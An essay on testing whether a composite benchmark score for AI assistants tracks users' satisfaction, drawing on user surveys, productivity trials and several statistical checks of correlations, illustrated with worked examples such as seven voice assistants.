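Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result of the 26 models, but it missed nearly four in ten dissatisfied users. All 26 were better at recognising satisfaction than dissatisfaction. If an LLM judge provides the measure of usefulness, a version of the assistant that often annoys people may look almost as good as one that doesn't.

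More detailed scoring didn't help models identify dissatisfied users. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 a yes-or-no question, the models identified between 56 and 65 per cent of these users. They identified 43 to 59 per cent when rating responses on scales of up to seven points, and 20 to 42 per cent when rating several qualities at once with rubrics from three existing evaluation schemes.

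This result matters for composites because a multi-quality rubric is one. The comparison does give the yes-or-no question an advantage, since that question has the same form as the feedback it is meant to predict. The rubrics may still help a developer find out why a response failed, but scoring each part of helpfulness separately did not make the judges better at predicting users' feedback. Asking the judge to work out first what sort of person the user was and what they wanted did raise accuracy, by 4.5 points on average across five models.

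The specially trained model is a reward model, trained to predict how people will rate a response. Hong and colleagues built it from Tencent's Hunyuan 3 using 17,106 conversations with explicit feedback. They used it to score new responses from the 26 models to 4,900 requests that the original assistant had handled badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1 per cent of its responses predicted to satisfy the user. In a harder test, the models replied to 500 complaints. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but only 12.8 per cent of its replies were predicted to satisfy the user.

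No users saw these new responses, so the scores are predictions. In a small check of 30 requests, five experts preferred the response that the reward model had labelled good 83 per cent of the time. This shows agreement with hired experts, who had matched users' feedback only 66 to 74 per cent of the time in the earlier test. The reward model was also trained on feedback from one assistant's users, and may reflect preferences that other users don't share.

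The choice of judge can reverse the results. The reward model gave GPT-5.2 the second-lowest score of the 26 models, at 30.8 per cent. When GPT-5.2 judged the responses of 18 models, it ranked its own first, at 78.3 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also asked whether newer models give users a better experience. Across 16 models, release date had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the share of responses that the reward model rated favourably. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be very strong or almost absent. Without the small, cheap models, the correlation was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant. These results are too uncertain to show whether users notice progress.

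The models ranked in broadly the same order when the researchers repeated the exercise on three English-language benchmarks. But the same reward model scored all four sets of responses, so some of that consistency may come from its biases.

### Surveys of people who use chat assistants

A survey can ask users directly whether they find an assistant useful. Lewis and Sauro (2025), in *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, report a survey by their research firm, MeasuringU. In January and February 2025, 153 Americans rated ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, about 50 for each. One questionnaire, the UX-Lite, has two statements, one about ease of use and one about usefulness ("This product's features meet my needs").

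Gemini scored 84.5 out of 100 on the UX-Lite, ChatGPT 81.5 and Claude 77.3. Only the difference between Gemini and Claude was statistically significant, and only barely. The three did not differ significantly on a longer usability questionnaire or in how likely people were to recommend them. Users of all three rated ease of use above usefulness, so a developer who wants to test usefulness should use the UX-Lite's usefulness statement alone rather than the combined score.

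MeasuringU surveyed 420 Americans in May 2026, this time including Grok. *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* (Ray and Scott, 2026), a news brief, summarises the results. Its byline suggests that an AI wrote part of it, but the one comparison it gives from 2025 matches MeasuringU's own figures. Combined scores for ease and usefulness ranged from 77.8 for Grok to 83.3 for ChatGPT, and the differences were not significant.

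Recommendations differed more, with a Net Promoter Score of 28 for Claude and 7 for ChatGPT. The score is the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 out of 10 for how likely they are to recommend a product, minus the percentage who give 6 or less. It can run from −100 to 100 and is noisy in small samples. If the four products had equal numbers of respondents, and about a third of people gave a 7 or 8, the margin of error on the 21-point gap would also be about 21 points (author's own calculation).

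Other surveys disagree about which assistant is ahead. *AI Platforms* (2026), from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), scores six assistants between 71 and 76 in March 2026, with Gemini first and Claude three points behind. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) covers a YouGov survey from March to July that gave Claude a net satisfaction score of 56.2 and Gemini 46.5. YouGov included people who had stopped using the assistants, which may explain part of the difference. A composite that ranked Claude above Gemini would agree with YouGov and contradict ACSI.

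Different assistants also attract different people. On MeasuringU's ten-point checklist of technical experience, ChatGPT users averaged 4.7, Gemini users 5.8 and Claude users 7.0. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of American adults ever use ChatGPT and 6 per cent use Claude. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures are 19 and 1 per cent, so a survey of current users will include few older people who use Claude.

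People's history with other assistants may also affect their ratings. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 survey responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. But people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. An outside survey can't easily separate that kind of loyalty from quality, but the developer of versions A to E can do so by assigning users to versions at random.

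### Why close scores can hide a real correlation

If users rate all the assistants about equally, even a good composite may fail to correlate with their ratings. Part of the small difference between any two averages comes from which users happened to answer, and no composite can predict that part. If the composite itself has no random error, then roughly

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion)

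Reliability here is the share of the variance between the assistants' averages that reflects real differences.

The six ACSI scores are 76, 74, 73, 73, 71 and 71, and their variance is 3.6. If, for illustration, each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is typical for a survey of moderate size, sampling error would account for 1.5² = 2.25 of that variance. This would leave 1.35 for real differences, so the reliability would be 1.35 / 3.6, or about 0.38. Even if a composite tracked real satisfaction perfectly, its expected correlation with the survey would be only about 0.61. With six assistants, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the developer would probably conclude that a perfect composite had failed.

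Surveying four times as many people would halve the standard error and raise the expected correlation to 0.84. Adding more assistants would lower the correlation needed for significance. The developer could also include deliberately weak versions to widen the range, but then the correlation would mostly show that the composite separates bad assistants from decent ones. The original correlation of 0.90 already has this problem because of version E.

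Surveys that found no significant differences also haven't shown that users find the assistants equally useful. With 50 people per product, a survey could easily miss differences that matter commercially.

### Whether users come back

Retention is the share of users who still use an assistant after some period, such as six months. It reflects repeated experience, including errors that people discover only later. But people may stay because their employer pays for the assistant or because they are used to it.

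Users may also keep an assistant they rarely rely on. Of the 170 users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers about their use of assistants, 82 per cent used two or more. Retention is therefore weak evidence of preference, and the share of their work that people give to each assistant would be more informative. Six-month retention also comes too late to help a developer who has to pick one of five versions to release next week. It is more useful for checking afterwards whether a quicker criterion favoured the better version.

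### Whether people get more done

The accuracy component in the developer's composite measures how often the assistant is right when it works alone. People using the assistant may be right more or less often than that. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared model accuracy with user accuracy on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement. They tested GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, on the questions directly, and recruited people to answer some questions alone and others while chatting with one of the models. Participants received a small bonus for each correct answer.

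Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. For individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Sampling error alone would have lowered it only to between 0.88 and 0.94. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how much people improved by using it was even lower, at about 0.26.

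The main reason seems to be that people don't ask questions the way they are written in a benchmark. Users entered the question nearly word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34 per cent of conversations. Chang and colleagues found that when users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, it had given them the correct answer only 36 per cent of the time. Often these users had left out information or asked something slightly different. In other cases, people noticed the model's mistakes, which helped Llama users more because Llama made more mistakes.

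Both models are now old, and people assigned an exam question may behave differently from people with their own question. The size of the gaps has probably changed. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a 20-point lead in accuracy, such as version C has over version A, will give users close to a 20-point advantage.

Chang and colleagues also show why a test of benefit needs to measure what people can do without help. When people answered a question first alone and then with AI, the AI led them to correct 54 per cent of their wrong answers and to change 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. A user's final score alone isn't enough to tell how much the assistant contributed and how much the user already knew.

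### Developers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about whether an assistant helps them. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was

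change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI.

The programmers reported their own times for each task, so the measured result also relies on self-report. But it is easier to report how long a task took than to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The researchers also recorded the programmers' screens, and the slowdown remained when they analysed the data in several other ways. Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and not to AI assistance in general.

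In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment to update the result, using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the original group and by 4 per cent for the new one. Both 95 per cent intervals included zero, running from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the original group and from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the new one.

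METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates are probably too low. So a measured criterion can leave people out too, and this one left out those who expected the most from AI.

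Other methods give much larger figures. METR (2026) analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the tool made tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the true gain, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't necessarily create ten times as much value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build, in minutes, an elaborate chart that would never have been worth a day's work.

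METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the survey asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Developers may therefore get much higher answers if they ask users how much faster they work than if they ask how much more they achieve.

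METR had no measured benefit to check the answers against. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had each given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. Two had published work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. To METR's knowledge, the 2025 trial is still the only study to collect perceived and measured gains from the same people on the same measure. It showed that one can be positive while the other is negative, but nobody knows how large the gap is for today's tools.

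### When perception is the right criterion

Perceived usefulness is still the right criterion if the developer wants to know which version people will choose, pay for or recommend, because those decisions depend on what people believe. The programmers who turned down METR's $50 an hour acted on their belief that AI helped them, whether or not it saved them time.

Perceived usefulness is also the natural criterion where no outside standard exists. In about a tenth of the HUMAINE conversations, users asked for personal advice. A researcher could check the facts in such advice, but only the person who asked can say whether it addressed what was worrying them. Likewise, only the user can say whether the tone was right or an explanation was at the right level.

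Perceived usefulness is the wrong criterion for claims about time saved, correct answers or safety. Users can be mistaken about how much time they saved and whether an answer was correct, and the HUMAINE participants mostly couldn't tell assistants apart on safety.

For versions A to E, the developer could randomly assign users to versions and ask each user, after a week or two, how much the assistant helps them do what they want. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, 400 users per version would reduce the standard error of each average to one point. A smaller group could do some tasks with the assistant and some without it, to measure the benefit directly. The developer should choose the main criterion before seeing any results, because with seven to pick from, one will probably agree with the composite by chance.

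## Correlating the score with users' ratings

Calculating the correlation is quick once the developer has chosen a criterion. Most of the work is deciding beforehand which assistants to include and what result would count as a failure. A developer who makes these decisions after seeing the data can nearly always find some version of the test that the composite passes.

### Deciding on the test in advance

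A sound test runs roughly in this order:

1. Write down the criterion, including the exact question users will answer and how long they will have used the assistant by then.
2. List the assistants. They should be about as similar to one another as the ones the composite will later have to choose between.
3. Freeze the composite's components and weights, then set the pass mark and the rules for missing data.
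4. Assign users to assistants at random and collect their ratings without showing them the scores. Don't reuse any ratings that already feed into the composite.
5. Average the ratings for each assistant, correlate the averages with the composite, and calculate a confidence interval.
6. Repeat the calculation without each assistant in turn, and publish the result whether or not the composite passed.

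A pass mark for the correlation coefficient alone is rarely enough. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) set five criteria for testing whether the AI models that best forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres also best forecast 33 real organisational changes. These criteria would work equally well for comparing a composite score with users' ratings.

| Check | Pass mark | Result |
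|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across 12 models | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation after dropping one source of real changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation after dropping one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Evidence that the models differ on the real changes at all | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

The last check is easy to forget, but it matters because there is no true order for a composite to match if users like all the assistants equally. Siddiqui and Perera fixed these marks on 29 October 2026, before they ran the benchmark. They settled the final list of 33 changes and added a sixth check on 2 November, when they had the benchmark results. Because they give the dates, readers can decide how much to discount the later choices.

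Pass marks set in advance matter most when a result misses them. For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) registered a prediction that LLM judges would rank nine chat systems much as human voters had, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8 across the judges. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median was 0.67, and Han and Kim reported that the prediction had failed. Without the registered mark, they could have called 0.67 fairly strong agreement or emphasized the two judges that reached 0.89. They also disclosed that they had dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

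### Seven voice assistants

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, provide enough data to work through a complete test. They ran 18 audio models on 40 tasks from five existing benchmarks, put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the plain average, which gave a composite score with 40 components and equal stated weights.

They then recruited native English speakers in the United States to talk to seven of the models. Each participant had one ten-minute conversation with a randomly chosen model and scenario, then rated overall satisfaction from 1 to 6. There were 776 conversations, or about 111 per model. None of these ratings went into the composite, so the test avoids the overlap that affects the 0.9 for versions A to E.

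| Assistant | Satisfaction | Composite | Rank by satisfaction | Rank by composite | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 | 1 | 2= | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini (text model with speech software) | 4.51 | 0.498 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 | 4 | 2= | 0.91 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 | 5 | 4 | 0.86 |
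| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 | 6 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 | 7 | 7 | 0.72 |

The ranks and the last column are the author's own calculations from the published averages. Across all seven assistants, the correlation is 0.85.

Of the 21 pairs among the seven assistants, the composite orders 17 as users did, reverses three and ties one. It places Gemini above GPT-4o audio, and both Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral above GPT-4o mini, which users rated third. Users' average ratings also contain some random error, and the gap in their ratings between GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Omni is small enough to be due to chance. The other two reversals are probably real (author's own calculation from the standard errors).

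GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni have the same composite score, but their satisfaction ratings differ by 0.77 points, nearly half the distance between the best and worst of the seven assistants. A correlation of 0.85 between score and ratings allows for an error of this size, which would matter most to someone choosing an assistant. In conversations where the assistant had to do something, such as book a flight, GPT-4o audio completed 68 per cent of the steps and Qwen3-Omni completed 37 per cent.

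Gan and colleagues suspect that the composite misses conversational style. Of the 621 participants who had a complaint, 57 per cent mentioned robotic speech, stilted conversation or long-winded answers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from the seven assistants is mixed. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of complaints about robotic speech, yet users liked it more than its composite score would suggest. Ratings of naturalness were also less strongly related to overall satisfaction than ratings of response quality or effectiveness were.

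Participants separately rated how effectively the assistant helped them achieve their goals, which is closer to perceived usefulness than satisfaction. The composite has a correlation of 0.80 with those ratings (author's own calculation). With only seven assistants, the difference between 0.80 and 0.85 is too small to be meaningful.

### How precise the 0.85 is

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the uncertainty is about the same size everywhere on it:

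z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95 per cent interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For the voice assistants, r is 0.851 and z is 1.26. With n = 7 data points, the margin is 0.98, so the interval for z is 0.28 to 2.24. Converting these limits back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives correlations of 0.27 and 0.98 (author's own calculation). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a weak to an almost perfect correlation between the composite and satisfaction.

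The correct n is 7 because each data point is one assistant's average. Using 776, the number of conversations, would give an interval of 0.83 to 0.87, which is too narrow. Having more conversations makes each average more precise but doesn't help establish whether the composite would work on an eighth assistant. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.6 would take about 15 assistants. For versions A to E, the correlation of 0.90 has an interval of 0.08 to 0.99.

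The formula also assumes that the assistants are a random sample from a larger population. Gan and colleagues instead picked theirs to cover a range of designs and sizes, so the interval is only a rough guide.

The correlation changes little when any one of six assistants is dropped, but without Ultravox, the seventh, it falls to 0.72, and its confidence interval, from −0.22 to 0.97, includes zero. Ultravox is last on both measures and supplies about half of the numerator in the correlation formula. Dropping each assistant in turn gives correlations from 0.72 to 0.91. This range is narrower than the confidence interval for all seven, 0.27 to 0.98, but it shows only how much the result depends on any one assistant. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of AI story generation, points out that a similar range of its own isn't a confidence interval.

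Outliers can make a correlation badly misleading, as research in machine translation has shown. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed a 2019 competition that tested how well automatic scores for translation quality matched human ratings. Across 22 English-to-German systems, a score called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings. The correlation fell to −0.01 when two outliers, both terrible systems, were removed, so YiSi-2 was no help in comparing the other 20.

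Their rule for finding outliers uses medians, because one extreme value can distort an average and a standard deviation:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

robust score = (s − median(s)) / MAD

Here s is the human rating of each system, and MAD is the median absolute deviation. Mathur and colleagues set aside any system whose robust score is above 2.5 or below −2.5. They apply this rule only to the human ratings. A system that people rate as ordinary but that gets a superb automatic score is evidence that the score is wrong, so it should not be discarded as an outlier.

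Ultravox has a robust score of about −1.3 (author's own calculation), so this rule would keep it. A developer who relied on the rule alone would miss how much the correlation depends on Ultravox, so it is also worth recomputing the correlation with each assistant dropped in turn. The developer should also publish the correlation with any outliers left in. In the Gujarati-to-English contest, most of the automatic scores rated one bad system too highly. Removing that system raised the correlation for BLEU, the best-known of these scores, from 0.83 to 0.97, but it also hid BLEU's worst mistake.

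### Four models and thousands of correlations

Collecting more ratings can't make up for having too few assistants. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) collected more than 13,000 comparisons from 2,104 paid annotators. At least three annotators judged each comparison, using a seven-point scale to rate their preference between one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5. The researchers sorted the results into 55 areas, categories and subcategories of use, and correlated each with scores on 160 standard benchmarks.

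Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human ratings. But models that did better on benchmarks tended to get worse ratings for safety and for their handling of prompts meant to draw out harmful or dishonest answers. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. Reporting only one overall correlation would have hidden these exceptions.

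But the correlations rest on only four Llama 2 models, which differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. With four data points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from −0.45 to almost 1. Two random orderings of four models are identical one time in 24, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs of benchmarks and rating sets would rank the models identically even if the 160 benchmarks were unrelated to the 55 sets of ratings (author's own calculations). Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate here, even if they have nothing else in common.

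Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three dimensions account for all the correlations in the table, which they interpret as a sign of a few underlying factors in performance. But four models can produce at most three dimensions, whatever the benchmarks measure, because correlations use each model's difference from the average, and any three of those differences determine the fourth. The researchers then predicted each model's ratings using a regression fitted to the other three. The predictions were generally close, though the researchers caution that results from such a small sample may not generalise. Their data are stronger evidence that benchmarks track large differences in model size than that benchmarks can distinguish two versions of one assistant.

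### When the assistants are too similar, or too different

A correlation depends on how widely the assistants vary. If the relation between composite and ratings is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, then a narrower group of assistants will have a correlation of

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where u is the standard deviation of composite scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. Take a composite that correlates 0.85 with ratings across a wide range of assistants. Among assistants with half the spread, the correlation would be about 0.63, although the composite is no worse than before. Statisticians call this range restriction.

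Developers mostly use composites to choose between similar versions, so the correlation among similarly rated assistants matters. Among the four voice assistants that users liked best, it is only 0.18 (author's own calculation). That could reflect range restriction, a real weakness of the composite at the top of the scale, or chance, and the confidence interval, from −0.94 to 0.97, is too wide to tell which. Mathur and colleagues had the same difficulty with translation systems. In the German-to-English contest, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for those ranked first to fourth. They concluded that groups this small could not settle whether automatic scores are less reliable for strong systems.

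The opposite problem is a sample padded with weak systems like version E. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for generating the questions used to grade AI-written reports, includes a check for this. It compares rankings across all 59 systems that teams entered in a competition, then across only the 12 that remain when each team is limited to the entry it marked as its highest priority. The rank correlation changed by just 0.01. Because the teams had set those priorities themselves, the researchers couldn't pick a flattering subset. The developer of versions A to E could ask colleagues which versions they would seriously consider releasing and repeat the test on those.

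Formulas can adjust a restricted correlation upwards, but a developer who will use the composite to choose among similar versions has little reason to apply one. The restricted correlation already measures how closely the composite tracks users' ratings among such versions.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Random error in the ratings lowers a correlation on average, as the earlier example with satisfaction surveys showed. Spearman's correction for attenuation works backwards from the observed correlation to an estimate of what it would have been without the error. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives it as

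corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The voice assistants' satisfaction averages have a variance of 0.329, of which sampling error accounts for 0.017. Their reliability, calculated as in the survey example, is therefore 0.312 / 0.329, or about 0.95. If the composite has no random error, which is nearly right for an average over 16,000 test items, the corrected correlation is 0.851 / √0.95, or about 0.87 (author's own calculation). Random error in the ratings therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.85 and 1, most of which must come from real differences between what the 40 tasks measure and what the users cared about.

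The correction is much larger and much less trustworthy when ratings are noisy. The six survey averages in the ACSI example had an illustrative reliability of 0.38, so an observed correlation of 0.70 with them would become 1.14, which is impossible. Schumacker takes a value above 1 as a sign that the errors weren't random and advises reporting it as 1. With six assistants, chance could also produce such a value. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that noise can also raise the correlation in a particular study, when the errors in the ratings happen to line up with the score, and that a repeat might then give a different result. In that case, the correction would raise a correlation that was already too high.

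Schumacker also repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that correcting a correlation doesn't improve the measures or their ability to predict. Muchinsky adds that corrected values aren't comparable with uncorrected ones or suitable for significance tests. A developer can report the corrected figure next to the original, but should apply the pass mark to the original.

### A score fitted to the ratings

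Gan and colleagues also tried to improve on the correlation of 0.85 by fitting the weights to users' ratings, as Walker and colleagues had done with telephone systems. They used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. With 100 carefully chosen test items, the fitted score correlated with satisfaction at 0.98.

To get the 0.98, the researchers leave out one assistant, fit the regression weights on the other six, and predict satisfaction for all seven. They correlate the predictions with the actual ratings, repeat this with each assistant left out in turn, and average the correlations. In every round, six of the seven predictions are for assistants whose ratings the regression has already used.

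A procedure that memorises the six ratings and guesses their average for the seventh assistant would score 0.91 by the same method (author's own calculation), even though it doesn't model what users like. That is higher than the 0.85 for the plain composite. A regression with 100 weights fitted to six assistants can nearly memorise their ratings. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.98 is inflated and say that it isn't comparable with the 0.85. They use it to compare one regression with another.

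They ran a fairer comparison in an appendix. For each of the 21 possible pairs of assistants, they fitted the weights on the other five and predicted which assistant in the pair users had preferred.

| Test items | Correct with the plain score | Correct with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| All 15,964 items | 81.0% | 85.7% |

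On the full benchmark, fitting the weights raised the number of correct pairs from 17 to 18. On the 100 chosen items it gained slightly more than one pair on average, and on random items it made the predictions worse. The published standard errors for these averages are small, at 0.4 percentage points or less for the chosen items. But they measure variation between repetitions with different random starting points on the same seven assistants, so they don't show how well the weights would work on a new assistant.

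The fitted weights may well be an improvement, but the evidence concerns only one pair of assistants. Gan and colleagues fitted the weights they released on all seven assistants, so anyone testing them will have to collect ratings for others.

### What each data point stands for

So far every data point has been an assistant, but some published correlations use other units, which changes what they show. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.95 between its benchmark and users' satisfaction. GPT-4 scored the answers of ten AI services to requests that users had submitted, and 420 people separately rated how satisfied they were with such services. The data points are six types of request, such as factual questions, requests for advice and leisure. The correlation therefore shows that the services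 scored poorly on the same types of request that left users less satisfied, but not that users prefer the services with higher scores.

A composite score can correlate perfectly with users' ratings across types of request and still rank two versions of an assistant in the opposite order from users. Suppose that for factual questions, advice and jokes, version P has composite scores of 82, 72 and 62, and version Q has 78, 68 and 58. Users rate P at 80, 70 and 60, and Q at 84, 74 and 64. Averaged over the two versions, the composite scores are 80, 70 and 60 and the ratings are 82, 72 and 62, which correlate perfectly across the three types. But users rate Q higher for every type, even though P has the higher composite score each time.

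Wang and colleagues ran a separate test across assistants. Five annotators compared pairs of answers to 400 questions and reached a verdict on 350 of them. The resulting ranking of the ten services had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark (interval 0.76 to 0.99, author's own calculation). This is the figure to cite for claims about which assistant is better, although the annotators were judging answers to questions other people had asked.

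Researchers who compare scores across assistants also distinguish two ways of combining the data. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes them as

sample-level correlation = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level correlation = C(X̄, Ȳ)

C is any correlation coefficient. In the first formula, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two sets of scores that the assistants received on request i, so the result shows how well the two measures agree about which assistant answered a particular request best. In the second, X̄ and Ȳ contain each assistant's average scores over all n requests. The system-level correlation, also called the model-level correlation, is usually the higher of the two because averaging cancels out much of the random error.

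The voice study shows the effect of averaging. Ratings of naturalness and effectiveness correlated 0.53 across individual conversations, but 0.95 across the seven assistants' averages. Averaging explains the high model-level figures better than the small number of models, which Gan and colleagues offer as a partial explanation, because a small sample by itself makes correlations erratic rather than high. A developer who saw only the 0.95 might conclude that naturalness and effectiveness are practically the same thing, even though many users found an assistant effective but robotic.

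Averages can agree well even when individual judgments are poor. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes an extreme case from research on search engines. The researchers kept 256 human judgments of document relevance and marked every other document as irrelevant without looking at it. Those blanket labels agreed with human judges less often than chance would. Even so, the resulting ranking of search engines correlated 0.70 with the ranking based on complete human judgments.

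The LLM judges that Han and Kim tested were much better than that, but the pattern is similar. The two best judges ranked the nine systems almost as voters had, with only two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order (author's calculation from the τ of 0.89). They agreed only weakly with the voter on single comparisons, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, partly because each comparison had only one vote and people can be careless or have unusual tastes. Another judge had a kappa of 0.05 and put 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Weak agreement on single comparisons can therefore occur with a good ranking or a bad one, so a developer has to measure both agreement and ranking.

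Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), then compared each person's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust a model's score after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all of a person's votes at once. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to capture what most individuals prefer.

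People's tastes surely differ, but these figures probably exaggerate how much. The average participant submitted 59 different requests and the study included 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of that person's votes (author's own calculation). A ranking based on six votes per model would be very noisy even if everybody had the same taste. The two methods also gave very different answers from the same votes, so at least one of the figures depends heavily on the method.

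Gârbacea and colleagues found some evidence that part of the disagreement reflects taste. The topics and writing style of a person's requests predicted that person's ratings of the models better than the overall average did, with errors 35 per cent smaller for Elo and 12 per cent smaller for Bradley–Terry. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the design of their prediction models by how well it worked on the same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated. To measure how much disagreement comes from noise alone, one could simulate voters who all share the overall preferences and cast as many votes as the real users, then compare their individual rankings.

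The developer of versions A to E can't measure individual preferences with the design suggested so far, because each user tries only one version. That design is enough to decide which version to release to everyone. If the developer also wants to claim that the composite can pick the best version for a particular customer, some users will have to try several versions and rate each one often enough for their preferences to be distinguished from noise.

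## Why a composite score correlates with its own components

The 0.90 correlation for versions A to E is a part-whole correlation, which is a correlation between a composite and one of its own components. Testing more assistants would narrow the confidence interval around it, but wouldn't remove the overlap between the composite and the helpfulness ratings.

For these five versions, the overlap accounts for all of the correlation between helpfulness and the composite. Helpfulness has a stated weight of 0.5, so it contributes 40, 30, 35, 45 and 25 points to the five composites. Subtracting those points leaves 38, 44, 46, 40 and 37, which come from accuracy, safety and speed. The correlation between helpfulness and these leftover points is exactly 0.

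### Deriving the correlation

Suppose the developer standardises every component, so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between one component and the composite is then a weighted sum of that component's correlations with everything in the composite, including itself. Its correlation with itself is always 1, so its own weight enters the sum in full. Dividing by the composite's standard deviation turns the covariance into a correlation:

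part-whole r = (wᵢ + Σ wⱼrᵢⱼ) / SD of the composite

SD of the composite = √(Σ wᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i and rᵢⱼ is its correlation with component j. The sum in the first formula runs over the other components, and the last sum in the second runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If the four components are uncorrelated, the composite's standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.34, or 0.58. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.5 / 0.58, or 0.86. The developer could replace accuracy, safety and speed with three columns of random numbers and still expect a correlation of 0.86.

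If every pair of components correlates at 0.5, the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.75. The standard deviation is √0.67 ≈ 0.82, so the correlation rises to 0.92.

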